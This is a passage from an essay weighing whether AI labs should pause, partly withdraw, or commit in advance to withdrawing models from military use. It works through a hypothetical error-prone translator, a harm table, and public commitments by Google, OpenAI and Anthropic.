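The example a lab sets by withdrawing can also lose its influence over time. When Google gave up Project Maven in 2018, the protests made it wary of any project that helped the US defense industry, according to Fortune (2026). Eight years later it accepted classified work for any lawful purpose. If Google's caution prevented some harm in between, that harm still counts toward *b*.

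Rivals might find it easier to copy a lab that withdrew over a failed test than to copy Anthropic's refusal, because they could run the same test on their own models without taking a position on surveillance or war. No lab has publicly stopped working with the Pentagon for that reason, so this is a guess.

### Fixing the fault or leaving in part

A lab can pause its service without withdrawing for good, by asking the customer to stop using the model until a repair has passed a test. This works well for a fault that engineers understand and can fix in weeks. In the translator case, officers would need human translators during the pause, and the lab should not restart the service just because the pause has become inconvenient.

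Caution does the least harm before anyone depends on the product, because *s* is then close to zero. OpenAI says it initially stayed out of classified work because it "did not feel that our safeguards and systems were ready". Waiting was a reasonable policy and harmed no existing users, though critics doubt that the safeguards were ready in February either.

A lab can also withdraw from high-stakes uses only. Suppose the military uses the translator both to plan strikes and to read foreign newspapers. The table splits the earlier invented totals between the two uses, with *b* assumed to be 0.

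| Use | Harm if the lab stays (*h*) | Harm if it leaves (*r* + *s*) | Less harmful choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning strikes | 8 | 5 + 1 = 6 | Leave |
| Reading newspapers | 2 | 3 + 2 = 5 | Stay |
| Both together | 10 | 8 + 3 = 11 | Stay |

If the lab treats the contract as a whole, it stays, and the harm is 10 units. If it withdraws only from the strike planning, the harm is 6 + 2 = 8, which is better than either staying or leaving completely. This is why the replacement argument is often weaker than it looks. A lab may cite the harm of abandoning harmless office work when it is really deciding whether to keep helping with strikes.

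Partial withdrawal needs the customer's cooperation, which Anthropic didn't get. Google left the drone-swarm contest more easily, perhaps because it was giving up a separate project rather than restricting a product the military already used.

### Promising in advance to withdraw

A lab could also publish the test score at which it would withdraw. The translator's maker might promise to stop supplying it for strike planning if the translator drops "not" from more than 20 of 1,000 new messages. The lab would choose that limit before it knew how its model would score or how much the contract would be worth.

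Chance would affect the result, so the promise should allow for a second test. A model with a true error rate of 1.5% ought to pass, but it would make more than 20 mistakes in about 8% of such tests. If the lab had to withdraw only after two failures in a row, on different messages, the chance of a mistaken withdrawal would fall below 1%. Officers should stop relying on the translations after the first failure, because someone could die if they waited for the second test.

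A public promise could improve several parts of the sum. The military could keep a second translator ready, which would reduce *s*. Rivals could adopt the same figure, which would increase *b*. The lab also wouldn't have to estimate *r* when it had the most to gain from a high estimate.

The lab might not keep the promise, however. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause training about two and a half years after making it. A contract term would be harder to abandon than a policy on a website, because the lab couldn't change it alone.

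The Pentagon might also treat the promise as a threat. In the September ruling against Anthropic, Judge Katsas wrote of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail. A shutdown would be much less unexpected if the lab published its threshold, gave a warning and planned the handover. But the lab would still control the restriction, so under that ruling it could be excluded unless the Pentagon had agreed to the restriction.

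The labs' best-known public commitments come close to promising withdrawal if a system fails a test, but none makes that promise. OpenAI's stated right to end its Pentagon agreement depends on a breach by the government, not on a failed test. The published contract text cites the Pentagon's requirement for "rigorous verification, validation, and testing" before AI is used in autonomous or semi-autonomous systems, but it sets no passing score and doesn't commit OpenAI to leave if a system fails. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave no error rate at which Claude would be too dangerous to supply. Anthropic's former promise to pause had a clearer trigger, but it concerned training new models, not supplying existing ones to a government.

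These examples don't rule out a firmer promise elsewhere, particularly in a contract, since many of the Pentagon's terms are still secret. A secret promise to withdraw could protect the people affected by a faulty model, but rivals couldn't copy it, and the public couldn't tell whether the lab had kept it.
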